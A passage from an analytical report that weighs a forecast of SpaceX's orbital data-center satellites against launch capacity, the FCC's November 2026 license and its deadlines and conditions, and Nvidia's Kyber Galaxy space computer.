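A severe shortage could make even expensive computing worth selling. The rental price of Nvidia's B200 GPU rose from $4.40 to $8.08 an hour within six months, according to an index that the investor Tom Tunguz cited in September. The higher price is almost as much as SemiAnalysis's estimate of the full hourly cost of a similar chip in orbit. But prices had begun to fall by late November, when an index covering five types of GPU was down about 14% in 30 days. High rental prices are also an even better reason to install the racks on the ground, as long as SpaceX can find power there.

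### Launches are the tightest limit

On this evidence, launch capacity limits Pu's forecast more than chips, racks or satellites do. The chips would add about a third to one year of SpaceX's planned purchases for use on the ground, and the satellite factory would have to double or triple its output. But Starship would have to go from one flight every five weeks to almost four a week, roughly an 18-fold increase, and maintain that rate for a year and a half.

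SpaceX can also store finished racks and satellites while it waits for rockets, but it would later have to fly even more often to make up for months of missed launches. Falcon 9 can't make up much of the shortfall because its schedule is already full. Johnsen also called orbital computing a market that needs Starship, because the cargo is so heavy and the buyers are so sensitive to cost.

If SpaceX did reach two launches a week on Musk's schedule, at 35 satellites per launch, the results would depend on how many of the flights carried Starmind:

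| Flights that carry Starmind | Satellites in orbit | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| All 156 from July 2027 | 5,460 | 1.5 GW |
| All 104 in 2028 | 3,640 | 1.0 GW |
| Half of those in 2028 | 1,820 | 0.5 GW |

The middle row gives about the same power as FUNDA's optimistic case. Reaching that much power would take every Starship flight in 2028, leaving none for Starlink or Moon missions.

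## 25 November to early December 2026: the US license and Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy

Two weeks after Pu's post, the FCC licensed Starmind, and on 1 December Nvidia and SpaceX announced a computer for the satellites. The license removed a legal obstacle to Pu's 10,000 satellites, and the announcement confirmed part of his description of the hardware. Neither is strong evidence of how many racks SpaceX will have in orbit by the end of 2028.

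### What the license allows

The FCC's Space Bureau released its order on 25 November, about ten months after SpaceX applied. The order allows SpaceX to operate up to one million satellites in six groups of orbits, at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to Canales. The FCC called the authorization the first in the US for a constellation of data centers in space. The approval is partial because the FCC put off deciding some of SpaceX's requests, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

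SpaceX has to meet four deadlines. The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding unused radio frequencies that others want, as Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The last column of the table shows how fast SpaceX would have to add satellites if it added only the minimum required by each deadline.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average pace since the last deadline |
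|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

Pu's 10,000 satellites are well within the limit, but these deadlines don't require SpaceX to launch them by 2028. It could wait until late 2033, almost five years after Pu's forecast period ends, and still comply. SpaceX also didn't have to post a bond, which a satellite company forfeits if it doesn't build what it promised. According to Canales, the FCC's new rules don't require one for a system like Starmind. The deadlines are based on the number of satellites rather than their computing power, so one working satellite of any size would meet the first.

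The FCC will accept a start as late as 2033, but SpaceX plans to start six years earlier, so the deadline is not evidence against Pu's forecast either.

Meeting the later deadlines would take much more than meeting Pu's forecast. With 40 satellites on each Starship, adding 250,000 a year would take 6,250 launches, or about 17 a day. If SpaceX had 10,000 satellites in orbit at the end of 2028, it would have to add about 13,000 a year to reach 100,000 by November 2035, not counting replacements. Pu's pace is therefore close to the steady pace SpaceX would need to meet the 2035 deadline, and Pu expects SpaceX to reach it in its first full year of launches.

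**Radio links.** SpaceX may use radio only to track and control the satellites, and only as a backup or in emergencies. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX must coordinate its use of two frequency bands with other operators and immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. Routine data has to travel by laser. That fits SpaceX's plan to send results through Starlink, but a satellite whose lasers fail could still receive commands without being able to do useful work for customers.

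### Debris above 600 kilometers

The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometers. Canales points out that nearly all the satellites in SpaceX's proposed layout would fly higher, so the company still needs approval of a debris plan for most of its constellation.

The thin air in low orbits gradually slows a dead satellite until it falls and burns up. This usually takes years at 500 kilometers but can take centuries at 1,000. A Starmind satellite would come down faster than most because its panels catch so much air for its weight. The same drag would make a working satellite use its thrusters more often in a low orbit.

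The FCC also deferred SpaceX's request to leave some dead satellites in higher orbits, or to send them into orbit around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up.

How much this affects Pu's forecast depends on how high the first satellites fly. His 10,000 would be 1% of the maximum, so they might all fit below 600 kilometers even if nearly all of the full constellation flies higher. But Notebookcheck expected AI1 to fly at around 600 kilometers, right at the limit. SpaceX may have to fly the first satellites somewhat lower than it would like, or get a second approval before it can launch thousands of them. Both seem easier than finding enough Starship flights.

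### The objections and the FCC's answers

Amazon (which is building its own internet constellation), the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) had petitioned the FCC to deny the application. Concerns raised in the case included radio interference, crowded orbits, debris and harm to the environment. In March SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), describing the satellites as a way to meet surging demand for AI computing.

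The FCC denied all three petitions. Its restrictions on radio largely address the concern about interference, since the satellites would rarely transmit by radio and could not claim protection from other operators' signals. The FCC left the question of debris partly open by accepting the plan only at lower altitudes.

The FCC declined to carry out an environmental review and ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. That complaint seems reasonable, because even if the FCC is right about the limits of its powers, the largest constellation anyone has licensed would go ahead without any US agency having weighed its effect on the night sky.

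Astronomers repeated their warnings in early December, as Keith (2026) reports in *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky*. They are mostly concerned about a million satellites, but Pu's 10,000 would already matter. The fleet would be slightly larger than Starlink was in March 2026, and each satellite would be 70 to 75 meters across, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. At Pu's average power, the fleet would have about 11 square kilometers of solar panels. Their brightness from the ground would depend on their angle and coating.

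The same goes for pollution from burning satellites. Pu's fleet would weigh about 28,000 tons if SpaceX reaches the power-to-weight ratio in its prospectus. If the satellites lasted five years and then burned up, an average of 5,600 tons a year would enter the atmosphere, more than twice the annual rate at which SpaceX was launching cargo in June.

The astrophysicist Adam Becker called a million data center satellites "a fantasy" in an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips (2026), *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*. His main technical objection was that heat is hard to get rid of in a vacuum. He allowed that many smaller satellites could together carry the necessary equipment, but said this would be expensive and difficult. His argument is stronger against a million satellites than against 10,000, and it concerns cost more than physics.

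The FCC did not try to settle that dispute. It considered the commercial viability of orbital data centers outside its role, so the license is not an official judgment that Starmind will work.

Canales thinks the evidence supports a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but not hundreds of thousands of satellites, because of limits on launches, cooling and chip life. The four independent cost models he reviewed put computing in orbit at roughly one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. Canales used to work at Viasat, which lost its petition, but most of his argument rests on figures that others can check. Pu's 10,000 satellites would be large for a pilot fleet, but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands Canales considers unsupported.

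### What Nvidia announced on 1 December

Nvidia introduced Kyber Galaxy at its GTC conference in Washington as the main product in a new line for computing in space. It has the same 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs as the ground-based Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia said it had designed the system with SpaceX to move some AI inference off Earth and to analyze satellite data closer to where it is collected.

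TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* describes the system as a third of the size and weight of the ground rack, but GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) presents both figures as Nvidia's targets. The system would weigh about half a metric ton, according to Faisal's *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (2026).

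If Nvidia reaches that target, each Starship could carry more satellites. Using a ground rack three times as heavy, at about 1.5 tons, would raise a satellite's weight from 2.8 tons to 3.8 tons and reduce the number a Starship could carry from 35 to 26. Over 10,000 satellites, the lighter computer would save 10,000 tons, or 100 full Starship loads.

Most of the satellite's weight is elsewhere, however, since half a ton is less than a fifth of 2.8 tons. Shrinking the computer doesn't shrink the solar panels or radiators, and the same chips doing the same work still give off the same heat. Kyber Galaxy is designed to carry that heat through liquid loops to radiators that unfold in space.

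Nvidia also had to adapt the hardware to conditions that a ground rack never meets:

- Charged particles in space can flip a bit in a chip's memory or logic, which engineers call a single-event upset. Kyber Galaxy can recover from such errors, according to Faisal. Recovery of this kind doesn't bring back a chip that has failed permanently, so SpaceX would still lose some computing each year.
- Ordinary plastics and glues give off vapor in a vacuum, and the vapor can settle on lenses and other surfaces. Nvidia chose materials that release very little of it.
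- The system has no internal cables that could work loose during a launch.

The first launch is planned for 2027. AiSeek's *Kyber Galaxy pairs 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs* (2026) traces that date to Nvidia's official blog, via CNET Japan, and Udinmwen repeated it on 6 December. Nvidia had said the fourth quarter of 2027 in August, so the schedule doesn't seem to have changed. The date isn't guaranteed, because Nvidia made the system's availability conditional.

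Musk said that "full rocket reuse with Starship" would make it possible to deliver the satellites on a scale once unimaginable. SpaceX had not achieved full reuse by early December, and Pu's forecast also depends on it to get enough satellites into orbit.

### How the announcement compares with Pu's description

| Pu, 10 November | Nvidia and SpaceX, 1 December |
|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs per rack | Confirmed, with 36 Vera CPUs |
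| Flat rack, 9 units high | Compact, but no dimensions |
| Liquid loop and outside radiators | Confirmed |
| 280 kW average, 350 to 400 kW peak | No power figure |
| About 10,000 racks by 2028 | "Massive scale", in Musk's words, but no number |
| Suppliers raise output from the second half of 2027 | First launch planned for 2027 |
| Two Starship launches a week in the second half of 2027 | Scale depends on full reuse; no launch rate |

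The confirmed points do little to raise confidence in the forecast, because they were public before Pu wrote it. The announcement would have tested his information if it had included a power figure or a number of racks, since those are his own estimates.

The flat shape is only partly confirmed. A standard cabinet is 48 units high, so a rack with a third of its volume would be 16 units high at the same width and depth. To fit that volume into Pu's 9 units, the rack would have to cover about 1.8 times a standard cabinet's floor area. That is possible on a satellite, where racks don't have to fit data center aisles, but a less flat box would match Nvidia's description equally well.

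The missing power figure matters more. Kyber Galaxy uses the same processors as the ground rack, which is rated at 156 to 227 kW, so the simplest assumption is that it draws a similar amount. Then 10,000 systems would total at most 2.3 GW, below the 2.8 GW average and the 3.5 to 4 GW peak that Pu's own rack figures give. Nvidia could run the chips at higher power in space to reach those figures, but nothing it announced suggests that it will.

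Nvidia's involvement makes it more credible that SpaceX will fly some racks of this kind, because a chip company is unlikely to redesign one of its main products for space without expecting to sell any. But Nvidia is reusing existing processors, so its commitment may be fairly small. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data*, notes that Nvidia is building the equipment despite experts' doubts about orbital data centers.

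### Whether Kyber Galaxy is Kessel

Pu's forecast concerned racks called Kessel, which resemble Kyber Galaxy but may not be the same machine. Both are compact, have 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and connect the GPUs without relying on cable blocks. SemiAnalysis had called Kessel a "mini Kyber" three weeks before the announcement.

But neither Musk nor Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president who presented the system, mentioned Kessel in their statements that day. The descriptions of the two also differ. SpaceX reportedly designed Kessel for use on the ground as well, and planned to buy the chips directly and have other companies make much of the rest. Nvidia presents Kyber Galaxy as its own product and as a reference architecture, a standard design that other space companies can build on.

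Kessel and Kyber Galaxy could still be one machine, with SpaceX building its own version of a shared design. Or Kessel could be mainly a rack for the ground and Kyber Galaxy the one for orbit. In that case, Pu's figure of 10,000 racks could be roughly right as a production estimate but wrong about where the racks are going.

The special materials and radiation protection may eventually help answer the question, because SpaceX has no reason to pay for either in a rack meant for Memphis or Texas.
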